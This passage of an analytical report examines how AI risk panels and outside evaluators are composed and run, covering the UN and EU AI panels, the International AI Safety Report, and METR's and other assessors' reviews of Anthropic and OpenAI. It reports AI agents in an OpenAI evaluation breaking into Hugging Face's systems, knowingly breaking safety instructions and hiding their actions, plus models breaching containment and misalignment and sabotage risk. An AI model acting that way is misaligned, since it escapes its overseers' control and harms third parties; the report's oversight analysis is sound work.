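The lawsuit succeeded only in part. In September 2025 Judge William Young refused to block use of the report but ruled that the group was not exempt from the law on advisory committees. Clark (2025) reported in *Judge orders DOE to release records on climate working group* that by December the government had stopped contesting the claim that it had broken the law's transparency requirements, and that the judge had ordered it to hand over the group's records. In January 2026 he also ordered the release of the names of federal employees who had commented on the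 report.

In its final judgment on 30 January, the court declared that the law applied to the group and that the government had remedied the harm by disclosing the records, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*. Bloomberg Law's *Climate Working Group Violated Federal Law, Court Declares* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs had also complained that the group was unbalanced, but the remedy was disclosure, not a new panel with different members. The Energy Department said that the plaintiffs had tried to silence scientists who thought the science was unsettled, and that the report remained on the public record. The Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing in September 2026.

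Meanwhile the EPA repealed the finding. Jones Day's *Challenges to EPA's Repeal of the 2009 Endangerment Finding* (2026) reports that 17 health and environmental organisations sued over the final rule on 18 February, and that a petition for the agency to reconsider followed in April. The argument that the panel avoided is now in the courts, where it may last for years.

The sceptics might have been useful on a mixed panel. Five people who doubt a consensus and know the literature could find weak points that its supporters overlook, provided the supporters are there to answer. Two or three mainstream climate scientists on the panel could have raised their objections while the text could still change. The group would have taken longer and might have split, but readers would have had both arguments in one document.

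An AI panel could include only people who expect catastrophe, or only people who think the danger is a myth. "Fairly balanced" is also harder to apply to AI than to climate. A climate panel could give most of its seats to the view that most researchers hold, but the specialists and forecasters who have studied AI risk give estimates of the chance of catastrophe that differ by a factor of 100 or more, so an organiser has no such majority to follow. Even a panel with equal numbers of worried and unworried members could consist entirely of people who depend on AI companies for their income.

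### Consensus reports, votes and minority statements

Some members of a mixed panel will probably still disagree when time runs out. On a panel of 12 judging whether a model's safeguards are adequate, for example, seven members might think they are, while five think the outside testers had too little time to find out.

With a *consensus report*, all 12 members have to agree on the text. They might settle on "the safeguards appear reasonable, but further testing would be valuable", which everyone can sign but which hides the fact that five members would have held the model back. Requiring agreement can help, because the majority has to deal with the minority's objections, but it also gives each member a veto. Objecting to one draft after another benefits the developer if the model stays on sale while the panel argues, or the critic if the release has to wait.

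A *recorded vote* would show a split of seven to five, and the panel could hold it on the day of the deadline. FDA committees routinely hold such votes. Kanter and Mankowitz cite research showing that at least 60 percent of them are not unanimous, yet the committees still finish their work. Votes also let outsiders check the panel for bias. Because the FDA had published how each member voted, Lurie and colleagues and Pham-Kanter could examine whether members with ties to a sponsor favored it. They could not have done so if the committees had issued unanimous reports.

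But a vote depends on who has a seat and how the question is worded. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes* notes that the FDA has put the same regulatory question to its advisers in quite different words, which may have affected their answers. On the AI panel, "Are the safeguards adequate?" and "Has the developer shown that the safeguards are adequate?" could easily produce different majorities, because only the second puts the burden of proof on the developer. The count also leaves out members' reasons, so a regulator who sees a seven-to-five vote can't tell whether the five distrust the tests or simply want a lower level of risk.

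A *minority statement* gives those reasons. If the five members write that two weeks of testing was too short and that four more would satisfy them, the regulator can order four more weeks. If they write that no amount of testing would make the release acceptable, the regulator knows that more evidence won't persuade them. The climate scientists' rebuttal provided some of these reasons from outside the panel, but only after the report had reached the EPA.

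Members who can publish a dissent have less reason to compromise. A developer on the losing side could write one for its lawyers to use, or a critic could write one to get press coverage. A page limit and a rule that each dissent must name the evidence that would change the dissenters' minds would make such dissents less attractive. The full panel would also need to see the dissent before publication, so that the majority could correct factual mistakes in it or discover its own.

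A panel can use these methods for different parts of the same review. Members may well agree on what the developer tested and what the testers found, and a joint text on those facts is useful because neither side can later dispute it. They can vote separately on whether that evidence is sufficient and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The industry member could help write the factual part but, as at the FDA, have no vote on those two questions.

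## Public AI panels that exclude or include interested parties

Some organisers of public AI panels appoint experts in a personal capacity, so that nobody on the panel speaks for a company, while others give companies seats or a formal chance to comment. The two approaches can overlap. For example, the UN's panel of independent experts includes employees of Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta.

| Body | Who chooses the members | Role of company employees | Who settles the text |
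|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | Can be members, in a personal capacity | The panel |
| EU Scientific Panel | European Commission | None for staff of AI providers | The panel |
| EU code of practice | Open to interested parties | Took part for their companies | Independent chairs |
| EU Advisory Forum | European Commission | Can be members | The forum, as advice |
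| International AI Safety Report | Governments nominate advisers | Commented on drafts | Independent experts |
| Google's 2019 council | Google | None from Google | It never met |

None of these cases has a comparison group, so they can show how each arrangement works and who accepts the result, but not which arrangement produces more accurate verdicts.

### How the UN chose its experts

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The Secretary-General holds an open call and recommends 40 people, whom the Assembly appoints for three years. At most two can share a nationality or an affiliation. The resolution bars UN employees from serving, but not people who work for AI companies. Candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that might affect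 their impartiality, and members must keep their disclosures up to date.

More than 2,600 people applied for the panel's 40 seats, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The United Nations' *Panel Members* page shows that at least eight of the 40 members currently work for companies. Five work for Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta, Salesforce and the Russian bank Sberbank, and three help run smaller firms. Most of the others are academics. The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* describes the posts as unpaid. This probably favours people whose university or company will let them do the work during paid hours, which would be harder for a campaigner at a small charity to arrange.

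Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in the negotiations, describes them in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Governments broadly agreed that the panel needed protection from big technology companies, but disagreed about protecting it from governments. Developing countries wanted governments to have some way to guide the panel's administration, and richer countries opposed any such link. Because governments could not agree on detailed rules, they left the panel's leaders to write its procedures, including the conflict-of-interest rules meant to restrain those same leaders.

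Members can also have national interests. When the Assembly made the appointments, Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest involving an expert nominated by Russia, as Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports.

### What the UN panel has produced

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report in July, after meeting in person for three days and online more than 60 times. Its reports do not need government approval, whereas the UN's climate panel takes six or seven years over each assessment, partly because governments review the drafts and approve the summaries.

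Its mandate is to document both agreement and disagreement among scientists. The report represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. Readers therefore can't tell whether 39 members accept a given sentence or only 25, or which members accept it, which may matter more. For example, the report concludes that there are no reliable ways of keeping control over highly autonomous AI systems. This conclusion would be more persuasive if the members from Google DeepMind and Meta had publicly endorsed it, because it doesn't help their employers.

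*The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) criticises the panel for smoothing over its disagreements. The paper also points out that the panel warns against developers assessing their own models, yet relies heavily on evidence from developers and groups close to them for its claims about what AI can do. A panel that summarises existing research can hardly avoid this, and replacing every company employee with a professor would not change who ran the tests.

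Consensus can also produce vague wording. The report defines AI only as machine systems that perceive, learn and act. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that this leaves out the people who design and train it. But elsewhere the panel blames harm mainly on design and deployment decisions, as Salvaggio acknowledges, and notes that companies in two countries build almost all the leading models. There is also no sign that the company employees asked for the definition, and forty people looking for neutral words could have arrived at it without them.

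The panel came closest to a risk review in September 2026, when it published a brief on one company's case. During an evaluation at OpenAI that summer, AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked. The more serious concern was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it warned that stopping this incident did not guarantee that more capable agents could be stopped.

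An engineer with the logs could check the finding about security. The finding about training depends more on interpretation, and a sceptical member might have offered a less alarming explanation of the agents' behaviour. The announcement doesn't mention whether anyone did, or whether any member stepped aside, although Google DeepMind and Meta compete with OpenAI and Microsoft is a major investor in it. The US National Academies' 2003 rules would at least have required someone to ask about these interests.

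### The dispute over the panel's funding

Four days after the panel announced the brief, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, AI companies it assessed. Ahmed also reported that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

UN documents confirm that the panel depends on outside money, some of it private. In its preliminary report, the panel thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, which Tucker and colleagues describe as rooted in technology-sector wealth. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is on the list, but the list does not cover the donors' investments, so readers cannot tell from it whether the donors are linked to the two companies. The General Assembly had openly invited private donations, on condition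 that they were made public. The panel has named its donors, but Tucker and colleagues found no amounts or conditions, and no declarations of individual members' interests. They added that this was "not evidence of capture".

The UN had set out its safeguards before Ahmed's report. Members disclose their interests and promise not to take instructions from any government or other source. The UN secretariat supports the panel without directing its scientific work, and the UN does not review or approve the findings. The drafting staff answer to the panel on matters of content. These rules should make it hard for a donor to order a change to a report. They do less to prevent subtler influence, such as a member's reluctance to upset a possible future funder, and outsiders cannot check for it while members' disclosures are private.

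The September brief is some evidence that donors did not buy leniency, since the panel publicly criticised OpenAI. It isn't strong evidence, because a donor can influence which subjects a panel chooses as well as what it concludes. Tucker and colleagues complain that the July report concentrated on frontier AI and catastrophic risk and gave too little attention to everyday harms. They think this emphasis reflects the research of some prominent members. If so, the problem would come from members' opinions rather than donors' money.

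The European Medicines Agency publishes each expert's declaration of interests in a searchable database. The World Health Organization discloses experts' interests before meetings and in reports, while the climate panel has a committee review them in confidence. Tucker and colleagues prefer the European agency's approach for AI. It would let researchers compare panel members' ties with their positions, as others did for the FDA's drug committees, but only if the panel also recorded each member's position.

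Banning every indirect tie would be much harder. For example, Tech Policy Press published the criticism by Tucker and colleagues with a note beneath it disclosing that the outlet had also received money from the Omidyar Network.

### The EU's independent experts

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets a stricter test for members of its Scientific Panel. Experts must be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, and their declarations of interests must be public. The Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta employees on the UN panel could not serve on the EU panel. As worded, the test requires independence from providers, so an employee of a hospital that only uses AI might still pass.

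Unlike the UN panel, the EU panel can send the European Commission a "qualified alert", with its reasons, if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The panel cannot order a company to do anything, but the Commission can then demand documents from the company or evaluate the model itself.

The European Commission appointed the experts on the AI Act scientific panel in June 2026. According to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, they held a special meeting on 9 October and then contributed questions to formal requests for information sent to OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission's AI Office asked both companies about every time a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed since.

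This is a good use of neutral experts, because a legal request can get them evidence that only the developer holds. A direct question about every instance is harder to evade than an invitation to describe safety work. If the answers become public, they would also help test the UN panel's statement that the OpenAI case was not an isolated observation of misaligned goals.

The experts first met in person on 23 November, when they were still deciding the scope of their initial work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. The Commission's account of the meeting mentions no qualified alert, so there is no verdict yet on which to judge the panel.

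### Companies helping to write their own code

The Commission took the opposite approach with the code of practice for general-purpose AI, which tells developers how they can comply with the AI Act. More than a thousand stakeholders took part, according to a Commission adviser quoted by Acosta in *Governing advanced AI in practice*. They included developers, other businesses, academics and civil society groups. Independent chairs wrote successive drafts, and participants commented on them but did not vote on the text. The formal process resembles an FDA drug hearing, where interested parties make their case to mostly neutral judges.

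But the parties did not have equal access to the chairs. Besides the general meetings, the Commission invited the companies that build general-purpose models to separate workshops. In April 2025 two groups that monitor lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that this gave big technology companies privileged access, while civil society had little chance to speak. The Commission said publicly that it held the workshops because the code would apply mainly to these companies. It also promised to share the minutes with the other participants.

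If a thousand participants each spoke for five minutes, the meeting would last 83 hours, so the Commission had to take most contributions in writing. Only a developer can explain whether a proposed test would take its engineers two days or two months, but a critic who reads the minutes a week later cannot interrupt to ask why a rival company manages it in two days. The chairs could have kept the workshops small and still invited one critic and one business customer to each.

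The chairs published the final code in July 2025, about two months late. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Acceptance among the affected companies was fairly high, but that does not show that the code is good. Companies might sign because the chairs listened to sensible objections or because the chairs weakened the text. Comparing the drafts would show what changed after each round of comments, but a reader would still have to judge whether each change was an improvement.

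The AI Act also created a permanent body for interested parties, the Advisory Forum. Its members come from industry, start-ups, smaller businesses, civil society and academia, and it gives opinions to the Commission and to the board of national representatives that coordinates enforcement. Businesses that use AI can have seats. The Act requires a balance between commercial and non-commercial interests, and between smaller and larger companies. It doesn't require one between companies that sell AI and companies that buy it, so the Commission could give most of the commercial seats to sellers.

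The EU includes or excludes interested parties depending on the task. They can advise through the forum on how the law works in practice, but only the independent experts can issue alerts.

### The International AI Safety Report

For the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the UN, the OECD, the EU and 29 countries each nominated a representative to an advisory panel, but independent experts led by Yoshua Bengio had full discretion over the content. More than 100 experts contributed, as did civil society groups and companies. The report makes no specific policy recommendations, so these parties have less to disagree about.

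The writers often deal with disagreement by describing it. In the January 2025 edition, for instance, they reported that some experts thought a loss of control over AI implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it had a modest likelihood but deserved attention because it would be so severe. This is more informative than a statement all three groups would accept, but it doesn't tell the reader how many experts hold each view or what evidence would change their minds. A government official deciding how much to spend on prevention would want to know both.

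Developers, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, were among the reviewers of the 2025 edition of the Safety Report. They could correct errors but not veto findings. The finished text does not show which passages changed after a company commented, so outsiders cannot tell a useful correction from successful lobbying. The climate panel publishes reviewers' comments with the authors' responses, and the Safety Report could do the same, with exceptions for confidential test results.

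Bengio leads the Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and was one of the chairs who drafted the EU code. When their conclusions about frontier AI match, the agreement is therefore weaker confirmation than it would be from groups with different leaders. This does not make any of the conclusions wrong, but a government that wanted an independent check would need to appoint someone else to lead it.

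### Google's council of 2019

Google announced an external advisory council on AI ethics on 26 March 2019 and closed it on 4 April, before its first meeting. It had chosen eight outsiders, including academics, a former diplomat and the head of a drone company.

The main objection was to Kay Coles James, then president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition to remove her, citing her positions on transgender people and immigration. One of the academics, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, had already declined to serve. Google then ended the council, saying it could not function as intended in the current environment.

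The employees objected to James's public positions, which the National Academies' rules allow, rather than to any financial interest in Google's products. They thought some views should disqualify a person from advising on ethics, and a rule about conflicts of interest does not settle that argument. The council never discussed a case, so its end is not evidence of how well such a mixed group would have judged one. It does show that a panel can be rejected before its work begins. An organiser could reduce that risk by privately asking the main parties about proposed members before announcing them.

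### A separate council for industry

*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), written for an Oxford research group while governments were still negotiating the panel, suggested a way to hear from companies without appointing their employees as assessors. The panel's main body would be an expert committee of 15 to 20 people with no direct ties to industry or government. This rule would exclude current employees and anyone paid substantial consulting fees, but not former employees.

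Companies and civil society would each have an advisory council. The company council would have seats for large developers, smaller firms, application makers, and deployers (businesses that use AI). Both councils would meet the experts at least three times a year and comment on drafts. Morse and colleagues expected companies to share more of what they know if asked regularly.

The experts would also appoint working groups of 15 to 20 people, with up to three members of each group tied to industry. Each group would approve its reports by a two-thirds majority. In a group of 15, six members could block a report, so three members with industry ties would need three allies. The industry members could explain how a safeguard works, but they couldn't on their own stop the group from calling it inadequate.

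Morse and colleagues proposed giving governments more power than the UN eventually did. A council of 40 countries would approve the expert committee's annual report, and 27 of them could change its wording. Any one country could add a dissenting footnote. No government can amend the findings of the actual UN panel, so it is better protected from governments than the proposed committee. It is less protected from companies, and at least eight of its members would fail the Oxford test because of their company posts.

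Under the proposal, the industry council could add a footnote to the annual report only if its members agreed unanimously, which is a weakness particularly for commercial users. Suppose the council has 12 members, and a hospital group wants to warn that a type of model gives unreliable medical advice. If each of the other 11 members has a 90 percent chance of agreeing, independently of the rest, the footnote has about a 31 percent chance of appearing. With a two-thirds rule, the chance would be over 99 percent. The members most likely to object are the developers that sell such models, so their customers' views would mostly appear only when the developers shared them. Letting each member publish a short signed comment would avoid this.

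The UN did not adopt the separate council. In July 2026, Common Dreams reported that the UN and its telecommunications agency were convening an AI for Good Global Commission, with the chief executive of Salesforce as a co-chair and the head of Amazon and a co-founder of Anthropic among its members. But the General Assembly's resolution gives the commission no part in the scientific panel's reports. The heads of companies that sell AI are also not a good substitute for a hospital or a small firm that has to rely on it.

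## Outside reviews of AI companies' risk assessments

The public panels mostly summarise research or advise on rules. Outside reviews come closer to having opposed parties judge one model. A company argues in writing that its model is safe enough, and an outside evaluator looks for faults in the argument. The nonprofit evaluator METR has done this repeatedly for Anthropic. In at least four reviews between October 2025 and November 2026, it agreed that the risk was low but also found mistakes and weak arguments, and sometimes reached the same verdict through different reasoning. METR has less at stake in the verdict than a customer or a rival developer would, and some critics doubt that it is independent of Anthropic.

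### Anthropic's case in August 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rates the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, as "low". Anthropic's previous rating was "very low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

Anthropic's case rests on eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly. The next three are about the models' inclinations. Anthropic argues that the misalignment it knows about would do little harm, that severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have escaped notice, and that misalignment appearing only in certain situations would also do little harm. Two more are about safeguards, which Anthropic thinks would probably prevent a catastrophe from the milder kinds of misalignment and are "somewhat likely" to prevent one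 from the most severe kind. The last two are that the company has considered the right threats and that nobody is likely to have deliberately misaligned a model.

Most of the argument is therefore that a model couldn't cause a catastrophe, wouldn't try to, or would be stopped. A reader who is very sure of any one of these can accept the verdict without believing the other two.

### The same verdict for different reasons

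*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed this case for METR in October. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training.

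This may look like a minor difference between people who agree, but it affects how long the verdict lasts. Suppose a company and a reviewer both put the risk at 0.1 percent, with these invented estimates behind it:

| | Company | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model is able to cause a catastrophe | 10% | 1% |
| Chance that it would try, if able | 5% | 20% |
| Chance that safeguards would fail, if it tried | 20% | 50% |
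| Overall risk | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Overall risk from a later model that has an 80% chance of being able | 0.8% | 8% |

The two agree about today's model, but their estimates for the later one differ by a factor of ten. A panel that recorded only "low" would miss this difference and might reuse its approval for a model to which the reviewer's reasons no longer applied.

Jurkovic and colleagues also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods used would detect a higher risk. The second doubt considerably weakens the reassurance. For example, if a method returns "low" 95 percent of the time when the risk is low and 60 percent of the time when it is high, a reader who was 80 percent sure that the risk was low should become only 86 percent sure after a "low" result.

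### Mistakes, and facts the public did not have

Some of METR's criticisms concerned things that Anthropic had apparently overlooked. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report's section on whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research. Part of the evidence was an internal survey about how staff used the model, in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

The miscount may not have changed much. If 15 people had answered and all had said no, up to 18 percent of all staff could still plausibly say yes. With 16 noes, the figure would be 17 percent. METR's larger objections were that the sample was small, the wording and answer options were poor, and people answering such surveys tend to be badly calibrated. It also thought Anthropic had neglected the danger that AI could greatly accelerate AI research before it could do all of that research itself.

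METR found fault with the report's argument and would probably have rejected its conclusion if it had only the report to rely on. It agreed that the risk was very low because it had better evidence from its own tests and from the absence of public reports of the model automating a major field. Part of that evidence existed only because the model had been on sale for months, so a panel deciding before release would not have had it.

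Such criticism can improve a document. METR published one review of the original report and another that anticipated Anthropic's corrections. METR (2026) likewise reviewed the 11 February and 3 March versions of a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. This process resembles devil's advocacy, except that the critic comes from outside the company and can publish both reviews.

In other cases, Anthropic already knew unfavorable facts that the public did not. The internal version of the August report included examples that the public version left out. These examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

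*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public and private accounts of how much AI was speeding up its research. Anthropic told the public that the speedup was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording was defensible, since Anthropic also thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, but a regulator who read only that wording would have been unlikely to guess how close the estimate was to 2.

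In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low. It added that the models Anthropic had in July might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

Outsiders have to take much of the reasoning on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which accompanied that review, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. That is a plausible safety reason and also a commercial one, and readers cannot tell how much each contributed. METR did, however, have the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them, and it published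 a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR also noted that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, so another reviewer with the same documents might have reached a different conclusion.

None of these reviews reversed Anthropic's overall verdict. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had also broadly agreed with Anthropic. If the risk really was low each time, METR was right to agree. But these reviews don't show whether METR would call a risk unacceptable when a large release depended on its judgment, or what Anthropic would do if METR did.

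### Terms of access

Under the terms of the October review, Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. It did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed no conclusions in response to its comments. Still, readers learn that a company had the power to veto a review only when it chooses not to use it, so a favourable or mildly critical review is more likely to reach them than a damning one.

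Anthropic has since given up that power over METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for METR staff and likened them to examiners who work inside banks. Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company cannot veto what they publish, though it can still require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and weaker publication rights.

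OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised similar access in September. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would each work within an agreed scope. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. The terms vary by assessor:

| Company and assessor | What the assessor examines | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
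| Anthropic and METR | Broad access to internal tools and information | Its own conclusions, with narrow redactions |
| OpenAI and METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run based on trial and reward | Its findings, subject to OpenAI's general terms |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the controls on them | Two reports, including limits on what it could assess |
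| OpenAI and Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal alignment tests work | A report on released models only |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Some findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the programme falls short of Altman's promise. Goodfire's part looks to him much like contract work for OpenAI.

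Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes one agreement in detail. Transluce's staff have six weeks from early December to assess a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses. They can read the models' raw reasoning and many records of past tests. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce plans to publish which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

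The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious restriction, because these models are often the most capable and a new danger may well appear in them first. Transluce can include such a finding in the unredacted report it gives to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the committee could act on it. Customers, regulators and other developers would not learn of it from Transluce.

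Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can ask the team to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Four months is long enough to study a training process in some depth, but too long for a panel that has to advise on a release a month away, unless the assessors can raise an urgent problem before they finish.

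### Who may talk to the reviewers

Documents rarely show which tests a team decided not to run, or which result worried the people who saw it. An assessor may have to learn this from an employee. Under the agreement that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo Research cannot publish something it learned in conversation with OpenAI staff unless it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

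Suppose an engineer tells an assessor that a monitoring system was switched off for three days. The assessor can look for a gap in the logs, but has to ask OpenAI if the logs are outside the assessor's agreed scope. If OpenAI refused to confirm the claim, readers could draw their own conclusions, as judges do in models of verifiable evidence, though the refusal would not prove the engineer right.

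NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive discussion. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

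The subject had become sensitive the month before, when OpenAI announced on 9 October that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. All three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was the job. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

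Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without knowing what information was shared and what the policies allowed. A company can have good reason to punish careless handling of secrets, even when the recipient is a trusted evaluator. But whatever the true reason for the dismissals, employees will probably consider what might happen to them before they speak to an assessor. The three researchers wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement on safety. A written rule on what staff may tell an assessor, with protection for those who follow it, would make staff less afraid to speak and make real breaches easier to identify.

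### How independent the evaluators are

Anthropic rules out financial interests and says its evaluators should also not depend on the company operationally. The AI Evaluator Forum's longer standard, AEF-1, sets out the minimum conditions for independent evaluations. Its checklist includes whether the company controls the evaluator and whether the evaluator has disclosed its conflicts of interest. Transluce will use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI.

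In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the AEF-1 standard is full of loopholes. The article responds to AEF-1, which people involved in the forum had pointed to after Bak-Coleman's first article on the evaluators' ties to the industry.

The checklist asks whether evaluation staff "simultaneously" work for the company or a direct competitor. It does not cover someone who resigned last month, finished a consulting job or is waiting for a job offer. Bak-Coleman points out that one person on METR's assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job, although the checklist answer on simultaneous employment was "No". The answer was accurate, and METR itself disclosed the talks. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by contrast, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

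AEF-1 does not expressly rule out an evaluator controlled by a competitor of the company under review, though the evaluator must disclose any shares the competitor holds. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI, though nothing public shows that Anthropic controls Goodfire. A tie to a rival could make an assessor harsher, but it did not seem to on the FDA's drug committees. American heart associations let panel members with such a tie discuss the affected recommendations but not vote on them. This rule would be harder to apply to an assessor who writes the whole report.

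The most difficult problem is future access. An evaluator who wants to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism, even if it has no shares in the company or job offer from it. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, and Transluce will write up its first findings before the terms of that assessment are final. Disclosure makes readers aware of this pressure but does not remove it. If a regulator or a separate fund chose the assessors instead, the company would have less power to drop one that embarrassed it.

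These rules can be too strict to be useful. Few people know how to test a frontier model, and a four-year ban could exclude a good share of them, since many learned at a frontier company or may want to work at one. A shorter cooling-off period with full disclosure might be a better compromise. OpenAI's protocols for its assessors include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

Gyges (2026) made a broader argument in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, a month before METR's staff moved in. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges says that an accountant with comparable personal ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke its authority at any time. The comparison with bank examiners is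 weak on this last point, because examiners answer to a government and can return whether or not the bank wants them to.

METR's published criticisms are some evidence against the charge of capture, since a reviewer who only wanted to please Anthropic would probably not have called its report far from adequate. But friendship may affect some judgements more than others. So far METR has only had to tell Anthropic that its arguments are weak, which is easier than telling a friend to stop selling a product.

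### Attacking a safety case claim by claim

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) recommend testing safety cases with what they call a dialectical method. Challengers are explicitly assigned to find "defeaters", which are reasons the argument may fail. The developer must refute each defeater or change the system or the argument. Barrett and colleagues want challengers both inside and outside the company because developers have blind spots about their own systems.

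One claim in their example case is that a model would not help attackers carry out conventional cyberattacks, even without safeguards. Suppose a developer supports it with a trial in which people using the model did no better at breaking into test networks than people without it. The review might go like this:

1. A member of the development team objects that participants had one hour per task, while real attackers have weeks. The team repeats the trial with a longer limit, finds the same result and records the objection as refuted.
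2. A security engineer elsewhere in the company notices that the model refused many of the requests. The trial had therefore measured the safeguards as well as the model's ability. The team repeats it with a version that doesn't refuse, and the claim survives again.
3. An outside fraud investigator asks about attacks that begin by deceiving an employee in another language. Every task in the trial was technical and in English. The team has no data on this, so the defeater stands.

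Barrett and colleagues show how much one unresolved doubt can lower confidence in a safety case. They took a fragment of the case with seven components, all of which had to be true, and treated the components as independent. To be 95 percent confident in the whole fragment, a reader has to be about 99.3 percent confident in each component, because 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. If the investigator's question lowers confidence in one component to 80 percent, confidence in the whole fragment falls to about 77 percent. A full safety case is much longer, and with 50 such components at 99.3 percent each, confidence would be only about 70 percent before anyone raised an objection.

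The developer in the example could test the model on deception in other languages, or narrow its claim to technical attacks and add a safeguard against other attacks. If there are many defeaters, Barrett and colleagues suggest ranking them by how much they could damage confidence or the argument's logic, how likely they are to be right, and how much work resolving them would take. Ranking also limits the harm a hostile challenger could do by filing dozens of weak objections to delay a release, provided the developer doesn't do all the ranking itself.

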